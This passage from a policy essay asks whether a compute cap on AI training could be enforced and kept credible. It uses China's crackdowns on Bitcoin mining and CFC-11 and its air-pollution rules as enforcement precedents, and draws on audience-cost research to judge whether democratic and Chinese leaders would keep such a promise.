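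Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives China about 145 EH/s, nearly five times the September 2021 figure and roughly double the April 2021 estimate. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Hashrate Index combines data from pools, machine sales and the software that miners install, as it explains in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Newer machines also guess much faster. At 250 trillion guesses a second each, 145 EH/s would take 580,000 machines. In 2021, when a good machine made about 100 trillion, 30 EH/s would have taken at least 300,000, and many more if most of them were old. The number of machines may have doubled or hardly changed, but the ban clearly didn't keep it near zero.

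In 2026, however, China's hashrate fell from about 125 EH/s in January to 115 EH/s in June, though its global share rose slightly because the rest of the world's hashrate fell faster. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes China's decline partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, but also reports that Bitcoin had lost about half its value since October 2025. That made older machines unprofitable everywhere, so enforcement can't account for all of China's decline.

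### Who survived the ban

Size mattered most in whether miners could avoid detection. One expert told CNBC that medium-sized miners were "100% screwed" because their electricity use was easy to spot. Small operators spread their machines across several sites. A miner whom CNBC called Ben had about 1,000 machines plugged into industrial power lines around the country and another 5,000 at two sites in Sichuan, where they ran on hydropower from outside the main grid. At one site he had leased the entire power plant. Mining pools also helped miners hide, and one set up a server for Ben that made a mine with thousands of machines look like a household with five.

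The authorities found him anyway. By his account, the state-owned carrier China Telecom noticed suspicious activity and told the central government, which told the local government, which called the power plant. The plant's owner liked Ben and covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, disguised his traffic better and started again. Beijing had the information it needed, but enforcement depended on the plant owner's honesty.

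Some of the miners worked for the state. Bloomberg (2021) reported that about a fifth of some 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining in Jiangsu province belonged to public institutions. In neighbouring Zhejiang, the Party's anti-corruption agency found dozens of state-owned bodies mining with public resources and punished nearly 50 people, 21 of whom worked for state companies or Party agencies. The NDRC responded in November with a new phase of the crackdown, aimed at industrial-scale mines and state-owned bodies, according to Caixin's *China Sketches Out Next Phase in Crypto Mining Crackdown* (2021).

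The best-documented case of local protection began before the ban. Xiao Yi was Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, and so outranked its mayor. Between 2017 and 2020, a local company posing as a big-data and cloud-computing business ran 160,000 mining machines there, which used 10% of the city's electricity. According to a state television programme described in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023), Xiao told city departments to invent statistics and reclassify the company's power use. He told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it, and he helped it raise 2.4 billion yuan in government financing.

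Other reporting supports the outline of the televised confession, which isn't the best source on its own. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) traces the scheme's exposure to a commercial dispute. Xiao's business partner stopped paying Genesis Mining, the foreign company that owned many of the machines, and kept the proceeds. Genesis sued, met resistance that people familiar with the case blamed on local protection, and turned to the German embassy for help. The case reached China's Supreme Court, and the attention revealed that the "supercomputing" centre was mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*).

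Xiao's life sentence should deter other mayors, but Fuzhou's deception lasted about three years, and he might have got away with it if his partner had paid his bills.

### Xinjiang, December 2025

By 2025, sellers and shippers of mining machines were telling journalists that many of the machines went to Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region in the far west. Outsiders could not check this because no public data breaks down the hashrate by province, as TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) points out.

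Inspectors arrived in Xinjiang in December. Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, posted that the world's hashrate had dropped by 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 Chinese machines had shut down. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, confirmed a shutdown with several people in the industry. One said the central government had started the inspections, while others said miners had attracted attention by advertising their sites on social media.

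The lasting effect was much smaller. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), about 200 EH/s of the drop came from two pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led miners to cut power use. Within days, pools with Chinese origins had recovered all but about 20 EH/s of their loss. That matches the fall from 145 to 125 EH/s in Hashrate Index's next estimate, although Philpot repeats the figure of 400,000 machines. Some miners in Xinjiang may also have switched off their machines during the inspections and restarted them after the inspectors left.

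In TheEnergyMag's view, officials had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the miners kept quiet. Harper adds that favouritism towards people close to the Party let mining continue in some places. In April, Philpot called the result an "enforcement-adaptation equilibrium", in which raids reduce the total amount of mining and miners move and rebuild.

Harper conservatively estimates that 100 EH/s takes at least 1.3 gigawatts. At that rate, the 115 EH/s left in June 2026 would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, for an activity that Beijing banned five years ago.

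### An illegal gas that foreigners could measure

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used it to make insulating foam. China reported that production had ended.

In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. The simplest explanation was that someone was making it again and releasing about 13,000 tonnes more a year. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

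Researchers narrowed down the source by comparing measurements of the gas from island monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This rise, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could trace the rest because few other regions had monitoring stations near enough.

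Beijing sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies and tightened supervision of the plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient. The inspectors reported seizing tiny amounts compared with what the air measurements implied. But by 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 below the 2014–2017 average and no higher than before the illegal production began.

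So Beijing could stop thousands of tonnes of illegal production, spread across small factories, in a year or two. It had failed to for about five years before that, either because it didn't know or because nobody senior cared enough. The foreign data gave it a reason to act and a way to show it had succeeded.

A data centre releases nothing that a monitoring station in South Korea could detect. The nearest equivalent is the cooling equipment at large sites, which satellites can spot. CFC-11 also stays in the air for decades, so scientists could work out emissions from years earlier, but a training run might end within three months and leave behind only some files.

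### Inspectors who went round the mayors

Air pollution control is a better guide to what Beijing can do without foreign help. In 2013 the central government set a target of cutting fine-particle pollution around the capital by 25% in four years. The region included Hebei, where steel supported many jobs and much of the tax revenue. Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement. In Xi'an, further west, officials stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes of monitoring equipment to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them.

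The centre first took control of air pollution measurements by installing automatic monitors that sent readings to Beijing without passing through local officials. The economist Michael Greenstone and three colleagues compared each city's readings just before and just after the change. Reported particle pollution jumped by 35% at once and stayed there, which suggests that cities had been reporting that the air was much cleaner than it was.

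Next the central government took over the inspections. Central teams started with Hebei around the beginning of 2016 and had visited every province by the end of 2017. They took complaints directly from the public, and about 18,000 officials faced punishment as a result. In 2017 the environment ministry also sent 5,600 inspectors to Beijing and the cities around it for a year of continuous checks.

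Fine-particle pollution in Beijing fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017, meeting the city's target. To cut pollution, some towns banned coal heating before they had connected homes and schools to gas, and people went cold that winter. But the improvement lasted, and the city's average had fallen to about 30 by 2024.

This case is an exception to the usual pattern of a campaign followed by a relapse. The inspectors came back for further rounds, and the monitors stayed in place. People in Beijing, including the leaders and their children, also had a personal reason to want less smog, because they had to breathe it. Ordinary residents, by contrast, would not notice if a company in Guizhou exceeded a FLOP limit.

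### Would a Chinese AI regulator stand firm?

*A Narrow Path*, the proposal by Miotti and colleagues for a 20-year halt to the most powerful AI, gives much of the work to national regulators, which would be independent enough of politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. One criticism is that this plan misunderstands China. Regulators there answer to the Party and depend on other officials for their careers, so AI companies and their local allies could wear them down. The regulators might overlook an under-reported training run, then accept a weak safety test, until they no longer knew what a leading laboratory was doing.

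China's record partly supports the critics. In the early 2000s it created a separate regulator for electricity, but the planners kept control of prices, and Beijing abolished the regulator in 2013. The Ant Group case, which critics also cite, is less convincing. When regulators halted the company's stock market debut in 2020, they were obeying the leadership, so they weren't independent. But they were also defying one of the country's richest companies, so the company hadn't captured them.

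A regulator may also not need independence to do its job well. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a ministry under Party leadership, yet by most accounts it has done its job well, with technical expertise and some international inspection. A compute cap also leaves a regulator less room for favours than a judgement about whether a model is safe, because it is harder to mislead an official about a tenfold difference in the number of chips.

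Local favouritism is a more serious objection. A city may see an AI company as its champion and help it delay inspections or tidy up its paperwork. Anhui province has long supported iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and Guizhou has based much of its development on cloud-computing centres. The Fuzhou case fits this objection almost exactly, including the performances for inspectors.

Local officials could do little to hide the companies most likely to break a high cap. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are national champions, and Beijing deals with them directly, though it might be reluctant to punish them. Local concealment is a greater risk with an obscure data centre that a city owns and rents out, especially if the tenant doesn't say what it is training.

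Companies might also evade the limit. In one scenario that critics describe, a laboratory trains several models just below the limit, partly on smuggled chips. Its internal review board certifies each one, and the laboratory then merges them into a much more capable model. The critics think Chinese technology companies would be unusually willing to try this because competition is fierce and internal oversight is weak. They point to the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rivals' apps.

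One bad app can't show that Chinese companies cheat more than others. Volkswagen, a German company with many review boards, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The merging trick is also less powerful than it sounds, because separately trained models usually don't combine into the equal of one large run. Drafters could remove much of the benefit of merging by counting all the operations that go into a final model toward the limit, though inspectors would still have to find the pieces. Smuggled chips are the hardest problem, because they don't appear in the customs records that made Beijing's ban on Nvidia purchases so easy to enforce.

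All of these objections assume that China's leaders want the cap kept. If they didn't, it would hardly matter whether local officials were honest.

### Is a training run easier to find than a mine?

How well central orders hold depends on the cap. The table gives estimates of what a company would need to reach each cap in three months, assuming it runs H100s at 40% of full speed and each chip draws about one kilowatt.

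| Cap on training runs | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 300 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,000 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 300,000 | 300 megawatts |

Ben's two mines in Sichuan drew 12 and 8 megawatts, and he kept both operating through the strictest months of the ban. Either could have powered a training run well above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run above 10²⁷ FLOP would need 25 sites the size of his larger one, linked by very fast connections, or a single site large enough to be visible to the grid company, the planners and foreign satellites. Gigawatt sites are even easier to spot. A city can disguise a large site's purpose, as Fuzhou did, but would have difficulty hiding the site itself.

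The economics also make AI training harder to scatter than Bitcoin mining. At 2025 prices, 3,000 H100s cost nearly $100 million, and few people would put them in a makeshift building powered by a dam that runs short of water every winter. A Bitcoin machine costs a few thousand dollars, works anywhere and earns money that its owner can spend abroad, which is valuable because China strictly controls taking money out of the country. A secret training run produces only a model, and if the company offers it to the public, officials may wonder how it got so good. So few people are able to break a cap, and Beijing already knows most of them.

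Local officials would have much less incentive to enforce a limit on AI computing, though, than they had to close cryptocurrency mines. Beijing had decided that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, so a mayor who closed a mine lost some tax revenue but pleased everyone above. Beijing wants more AI computing. The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set targets for expanding it from 2023 to 2025. The government's 2026 work report was the first to mention coordinating computing with electricity supply. Within months, the city of Huainan, in Anhui, was promoting its 19.6 gigawatts of existing and planned thermal power as an advantage in such coordination, according to CCTV's *Huainan Is Securing an Emerging Field of Synergy of Computing Power* (2026).

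Under a cap on training, Huainan's data centres could stay open and serve customers, so its officials would have less reason to resist than if Beijing limited the number of chips. But they would have to help police training, which they had spent years trying to attract. Xiao Yi knew that his superiors despised what he was hiding, but an official who hid a large training run could believe, perhaps correctly, that some people in Beijing would be pleased with the result.

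## Are democratic promises more credible because leaders pay for breaking them?

Democratic promises are probably a little more credible for this reason, but only if voters find out that a leader has broken a promise and object to it. A US president who publicly promised to cap AI training might lose support by openly going back on it. The president would lose no support at home by breaking the cap in secret, and might gain some by leaving an agreement that voters had come to dislike.

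Most research on this question concerns threats of war. Political scientists have tested promises much less often, and they have hardly tested promises not to build a technology.

### Why anyone believes a threat

Any leader can threaten war, and a bluffer will use the same words as someone who means it. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round this problem in the 1950s (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*). A state can tie its own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back down, and its enemies will then take it more seriously.

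Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that voters can bind leaders to their commitments. In his model, two leaders in a crisis can each attack, escalate or back down at any time. Backing down carries an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, gives a simpler version. Leader A wants a prize worth 1 that Leader B holds. If A does nothing, A gets 0 and B keeps the prize. If A threatens war, B can hand over the prize or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff of *war*, or back down, for a payoff of *d*, which stands for the political reaction at home.

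Suppose that *war* is −0.5 for A, so fighting is worse than never having started. If voters don't care about empty threats, *d* is 0. A would then rather back down than fight, B can work this out, and the threat achieves nothing. Suppose instead that voters would punish a retreat so severely that *d* is −0.8. A would then rather fight than back down. B can work this out too, and concedes if the prize isn't worth a war to B. A gets the prize without incurring the audience cost.

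In a real crisis, B doesn't know whether A would fight, and the audience cost makes A's threat informative. Suppose half of all leaders would fight and half would not. If there is no penalty for backing down, all of them threaten, so after hearing a threat B still puts the chance that A would fight at 50%. If there is a penalty, leaders who would fight can still threaten safely because they never back down, but bluffers risk the penalty if B resists. If four in five bluffers therefore keep quiet, B hears only 10 bluffs for every 50 sincere threats, and the chance that any one threat is sincere rises to 83%.

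In Fearon's full model, visible military strength and the size of each side's stake have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account before it started. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected this to help democracies, where voters can remove a leader without organising a coup.

The claim that democracies have larger audience costs is the weakest step in the argument. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that it isn't part of Fearon's model. The model assumes that audience costs exist, grow as a crisis escalates, and can become large enough to make war preferable to retreat. Fearon called the claim about democracies a "plausible working hypothesis".

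### From threats to promises

Carrying out a threat of war may mean doing something unpleasant, while keeping a promise to cap compute means continually refusing something attractive. In both cases the other side worries that the leader will back out, so a larger penalty for backing out should make the commitment more credible.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they break their word. A president could do this by promising on television that no American company would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because the speech would hurt the president only if the promise failed. Leaders can also sink costs by doing something costly up front, such as mobilising troops. A president could do this by having American companies move their chips into monitored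 buildings before China had moved any.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. A sincere leader whose hands are tied loses nothing, whereas every leader who sinks costs bears them. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, since a leader who has staked a career on a threat may have to carry it out. The equivalent risk with a compute cap is that a president stays in the deal too long after China has started cheating, because admitting that it had failed would be embarrassing.

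Politicians do seem to respond to both kinds of signal. In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that each kind affected how resolute the members judged a foreign leader to be (*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*).

Robert Putnam's 1988 article on "two-level games" explains how domestic obstacles can help a negotiator. A president bargains with Beijing and Congress at the same time, and a deal has to satisfy both. A country's "win-set," in Putnam's term, is the range of deals its domestic players would accept. Suppose Congress would accept any cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, and Beijing any cap up to 10²⁷. Any cap in that range is then possible. If Congress refused anything below 10²⁷, the only possible deal would be a cap of 10²⁷, the one that suits American companies best. If Congress held out for 10²⁸, there would be no deal.

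A difficult Congress gives a president more leverage in negotiations but makes the deal more likely to fail. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a leader wants to keep a deal but can't get it approved at home. Beijing has good reason to fear this from Washington until Congress approves the deal, and less reason afterwards, because members who could have blocked it have then supported it.

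### Does a hard vote make a promise firmer?

Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more credible, partly because a legislature that has helped make an agreement is less likely to obstruct it later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes commitment, in which an institution makes a promise harder to break, from signalling, in which it shows other countries how much a government already wanted to keep the promise. A vote in Congress could serve either purpose.

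To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cap is worth 20 to a president who means to keep it, and 5 to one who doesn't but wants the publicity of signing it. If getting the cap through Congress takes concessions and time worth 10, only the sincere president will try, so Beijing can infer sincerity from the vote. If it takes only 3, both presidents will try and Beijing learns nothing about which kind it faces. If it takes 30, neither will try. A political commitment is the weakest signal of the four American routes because it needs no vote, so an insincere president can easily make one.

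However, the concessions a president makes to get a treaty ratified are a poor measure of sincerity. If Kreps and colleagues are right, Obama had to concede more than George W. Bush for a similar treaty because he was more of a dove, not because he was more likely to keep it. Presidents also sometimes concede things they wanted anyway, as Nixon may have done over SALT I.

A vote also shows only what one president and one Congress want. Kurt Gaubatz argued in 1996 that this matters less than it seems, because democracies change leaders often but their institutions and voters' basic preferences change slowly. He found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. But allies usually have a common enemy and some reason to like each other, and Washington and Beijing would have neither in agreeing to a compute cap.

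Brett Ashley Leeds's 1999 study of cooperation between pairs of states is less encouraging. Leeds argued that leaders who answer to voters are better at committing themselves, while leaders who don't are better at adapting when circumstances change. Pairs of democracies cooperated most, followed by pairs of autocracies. Mixed pairs, like China and the United States, cooperated least.

### When would a leader keep a cap? An illustration

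The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a leader can break a compute cap by secretly letting a government laboratory or a favoured company train a larger model. Breaking it brings a gain *G*. Voters find out with probability *p*, in which case the leader pays an audience cost *A*. The leader keeps the cap if

*p* × *A* > *G*.

The table sets the gain at 10.

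| Situation | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Audience cost (*A*) | *p* × *A* | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious voters, well-hidden breach | 5% | 100 | 5 | cheats |
| Furious voters, likely exposure | 50% | 100 | 50 | keeps the cap |
| Annoyed voters, likely exposure | 50% | 30 | 15 | keeps the cap |
| Annoyed voters, well-hidden breach | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | cheats |
| Voters who want to leave | any | −20 | below zero | leaves openly |

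The leader whose voters would be furious cheats because the breach is well hidden, while the leader whose voters would only be annoyed does not, because the chance of exposure is 50%. To keep a leader honest, the chance of exposure has to be above 10% if the audience cost is 100, and above 33% if it is 30. If the audience cost is 10 or less, even certain exposure isn't enough.

In the last row, the audience cost is negative. Suppose the leader would lose 30 for breaking a promise, but gain 50 for ending the cap because voters have come to think it is handing the future to China. The leader gains 20 overall by going back on the promise and has no reason to hide it. The leader might not even have to break the agreement if, like the MIRI draft, it allows withdrawal on notice.

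The chance that voters learn of a violation depends partly on the size of the cap. Satellites would probably miss a run just above 10²⁵ FLOP, so voters would have to hear of it from an employee, a journalist or a member of Congress. If Chinese intelligence found it first, Beijing could announce it, but many Americans would not believe the claim.

Research on audience costs supports including exposure in the model. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, ties these costs to what citizens can learn about the quality of a policy. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the mechanism doesn't work without a free press. A free press gives the United States an advantage, but a weaker one for secret military programmes, which reporters and most members of Congress know little about.

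Timing matters too, because voters can punish only a leader who is still in office. Suppose the audience cost is 40 and there is a 50% chance that a breach eventually comes out. If the leader stays in power indefinitely, the expected cost is 20, which is enough to deter a breach that gains 10. But if the chance that it comes out before the leader's term ends is only 20%, the expected cost falls to 8, and the leader cheats. China's illegal CFC-11 production went on for about five years before scientists reported it, which is about a year longer than an American presidential term.

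### What voters say

Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases. If the theory is right, leaders who would be punished heavily for an empty threat avoid making one, so the largest penalties never appear in the record. Tomz avoided this problem by asking people about hypothetical crises.

In one experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Both stories ended with the invader in control. Among those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out.

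The difference of 16 percentage points is the audience cost, and Tomz puts the likely range at 10 to 22 points. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), which first reported the experiment, found that the audience cost rises with the level of escalation and is especially clear among politically active citizens.

In 2006 Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to 47 members of the British House of Commons and asked how voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The sample was small, but the MPs seem to have feared voters more than the American survey suggests they needed to. This supports the theory, which depends on what leaders expect. The MPs were less sure that democratic leaders face a greater risk than dictators. Asked who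 would be more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose a democratic leader and 32% a dictator, a gap that could be chance.

Most experiments of this kind had used Americans. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the audience-cost experiment and three other well-known ones in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, after publicly registering their plans. The results generally held across the seven countries. The supplement to the study, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports that the audience-cost effect among 2,004 people in Brazil was about eleven times its standard error, so it was almost certainly not due to chance.

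People in many democracies say they dislike empty threats, but it is less clear why. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that a president who makes an empty threat has both threatened war and failed to follow through, while a president who stays out has done neither. Some people may object to the threat itself, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. To measure this cost separately, they added to their experiment a president who carries out the threat. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the audience cost depends on whether a leader's supporters are hawks or doves.

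A promise to cap compute is not a threat, so the belligerence cost would not apply. Only the part of the 16 points due to inconsistency could apply.

Even that part may be overstated. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research by Nomikos and Sambanis, who argue that people disapprove of inconsistent politicians on any subject. A survey about an inconsistent politician will therefore record disapproval whether or not respondents care about their country's reputation abroad. In their account, voters mainly judge whether the leader is competent.

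Other survey research, reported in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011), suggests that presidents can sometimes make backing down so politically damaging that they would rather fight a war they won't win. This probably requires a president to talk about little else for weeks, which seems more likely for an invasion than for a limit on computing power.

### What leaders did in real crises

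Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found very few. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They found no clear case in which the public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. Such a case would have been the best evidence for the theory.

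They give several reasons. Leaders prefer vague threats that leave them a way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is any good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters also care about national honour, but they do so whether or not anyone has made a threat.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a weak example of threats made credible by the punishment a leader would face for breaking them. President Kennedy made public threats, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, removed his missiles. Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed in private that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But even before the public knew about the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba, and Kennedy had issued his warning in September partly to satisfy them. He would have been in political trouble for doing nothing even if he had made no threats.

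Khrushchev also seems to have paid little attention to Kennedy's domestic problems. He consulted no experts on the United States and ignored his foreign minister's warning that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in America. Snyder and Borghard cite research suggesting that Mao Zedong made a similar mistake in 1959, when he took criticism in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government was doing. An audience cost can't reassure a foreign leader who doesn't know it exists. Today's Chinese officials know far more about American politics, but the CCTV post before the September talks raised the question of whether Washington could make its own companies obey, not whether voters would be angry if it failed.

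As part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviets that he would remove American missiles from Turkey. Making the promise publicly would have been harder, because he feared that allies would think him unreliable. He kept it, although American voters could not have punished him for breaking a promise they had never heard of.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen crises between 1875 and 1962 that involved a great-power democracy and ended without war. The course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)* list the crises and include extracts from his argument. In the 1877–78 crisis between Britain and Russia, for instance, he found no precise commitment by the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, that voters could have blamed him for breaking. He argued that democratic leaders generally avoid commitments that would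 be hard to back out of, and that their opponents take little notice when they do make them.

Slantchev replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If public commitments don't bind leaders, leaders have no reason to avoid them, and if they do bind, it would be strange for opponents to keep ignoring them. He also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and his government then suffered serious political damage over a settlement that Germans found humiliating. But Slantchev agreed that other factors better explain how many crises ended.

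Statistical studies once seemed to show that democracies win more of their confrontations. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined these studies in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. Snyder and Borghard report that Downes and Sechser found a large proportion of the cases in the usual databases involved no threat of the kind the theory is about. When they looked only at real demands backed by threats of force, democracies did no better than other states.

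In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco fitted a model of escalation to disputes between 1993 and 2007 to estimate how large each country's audience costs would have to be to explain its behaviour. Press freedom and the rules for removing a leader both affected the size of those costs. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that audience costs are a myth, though they depend on the model being roughly right.

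### A promise not to build something

Snyder and Borghard tested only threats and took no position on whether promises work the same way. In the experiment closest to a compute cap, a president promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans punished this, though less than they punished an empty threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021. Respondents again punished presidents who backed out of a threat, but a president who went to war after promising not to lost no support compared with one who had been consistent.

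This result weakens the hope that voters will enforce a cap, since a cap is also a promise not to act. If voters forgive a leader for breaking a promise not to fight, they may well forgive one for breaking a promise not to train a model. But one experiment can't settle the matter, and people may rally round a president at war in a way that they wouldn't for a training run.

Research on economic agreements supports the same conclusion. Chaudoin (2012) separates people's dislike of broken promises from their dislike of the resulting policy. In the published version of the study, people with firm views on trade cared little about whether a policy broke an agreement, and the promise mattered mainly to those without firm views. Many ordinary voters have no firm view on FLOP limits, so the promise might influence them. But the people most likely to notice a breach, such as AI company executives,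 their investors and safety campaigners, would already have made up their minds. The companies would also have more money to spend arguing that the president was right to drop the cap.

Presidents can also usually find an excuse for breaking a promise. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. With a compute cap, the obvious excuse would be new information that China was cheating. Voters could hardly check this because the evidence would be secret, and many would find it easy to believe, since Bessent has already told them that the Chinese won't pause.

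Many voters might not notice the breach. A military crisis fills the news for days or weeks, while an arms agreement can last for decades with almost no public attention. Most Americans knew little or nothing about New START even as the Senate prepared to vote on it.

A numerical cap has the advantage of being clearer than most threats. Leaders escape blame for an empty threat by saying that "grave consequences" never meant war. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap is 10²⁵ would be harder to explain away, provided the agreement specifies how to count post-training and merged models. The Shenzhen pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is vaguer, so it would be hard to show that either side had broken it.

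Openness could also make American promises more credible, even if voters would not punish a violation. If an American newspaper reports a secret training run, Beijing can read the report, demand an explanation and suspend its own compliance. The risk of losing China's compliance might deter a president who did not fear the next election, but only if the president valued that compliance. Chinese promises would gain much less credibility this way, because no newspaper in China could publish such a report.

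Beijing could also learn much from how the opposition party votes. According to Snyder and Borghard, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz found that democratic leaders rarely make irrevocable threats unless the opposition agrees with the policy. Foreign governments may believe such threats because the country is united behind them, whatever voters think of broken promises. If both parties supported a compute cap, the next president, from either party, would probably want to keep it. A vote split along party lines, like the one on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, would give Beijing much less reason for confidence, even if Democrats had enough votes to pass the cap.

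## Would China's leaders pay a price for breaking a promise?

China's leaders would probably suffer little at home for breaking a promise, but perhaps a lot abroad if another country caught them. They don't face voters, but autocrats can lose their jobs too. Nikita Khrushchev faced criticism in Moscow for pulling Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, and two years later his colleagues removed him.

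### When elites can punish an autocrat

Fearon expected democracies to have larger audience costs, but in 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that most autocrats also have an audience to fear, the generals, ministers and party bosses who keep them in office. In her theory, this audience makes a leader's threats credible if three conditions hold. Its members must be able to act together against the leader. They must think worse of a leader who backs down from a threat than of one who never made it. And foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

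Officials find it difficult to act together against a leader because anyone who joins a plot goes to prison unless enough others join too. If enough do, the plotters enter the next government. Suppose, for illustration, that an official would gain 10 if the leader fell and lose 50 if the plot failed. Joining would make sense only if the plot had more than an 83% chance of success. If failure meant losing only a job worth 10, the chance would only need to be above 50%.

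A leader who controls the secret police can severely punish officials who join a failed plot. If the leader also hands out the top jobs, officials have less reason to want a plot to succeed, because they would probably lose their jobs too. Weeks calls such regimes personalist, and Kim Il Sung's North Korea is an example. In a party-based regime, the party controls the police and the jobs. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him of the plot against him, and nearly all senior Soviet officials kept their posts after it succeeded.

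Weeks tested the theory on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. The estimated chance was about 27% when the challenger was a democracy, about the same when it was a single-party state, and 48% when it was a personalist regime, which suggests that targets took personalist regimes less seriously. But the data came from the kind of database that Downes and Sechser criticised. Researchers who later corrected its errors found no difference between types of regime, so the theory's reasoning is more persuasive than these estimates.

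### Party rule or Xi's rule?

Researchers have usually classed China as a party-based regime. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) called it a single-party state, the type of autocracy in which scholars most expect to find audience costs. The paper is dated 1 March 2018, ten days before the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit that would have ended Xi's presidency in 2023.

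The old label is still defensible. The Party fills almost every important post in the country, and its elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. According to *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025), Xi has brought the Party back into every part of government and society, under the slogan that it "leads everything".

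But strengthening the Party also strengthens its leader. The classification Weeks used treats a regime as more personalist if the leader personally controls the security forces and if high office depends on the leader's favour. Both now seem true of China. Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. In 2022 he took a third term as Party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, with allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission whom Xi had promoted.

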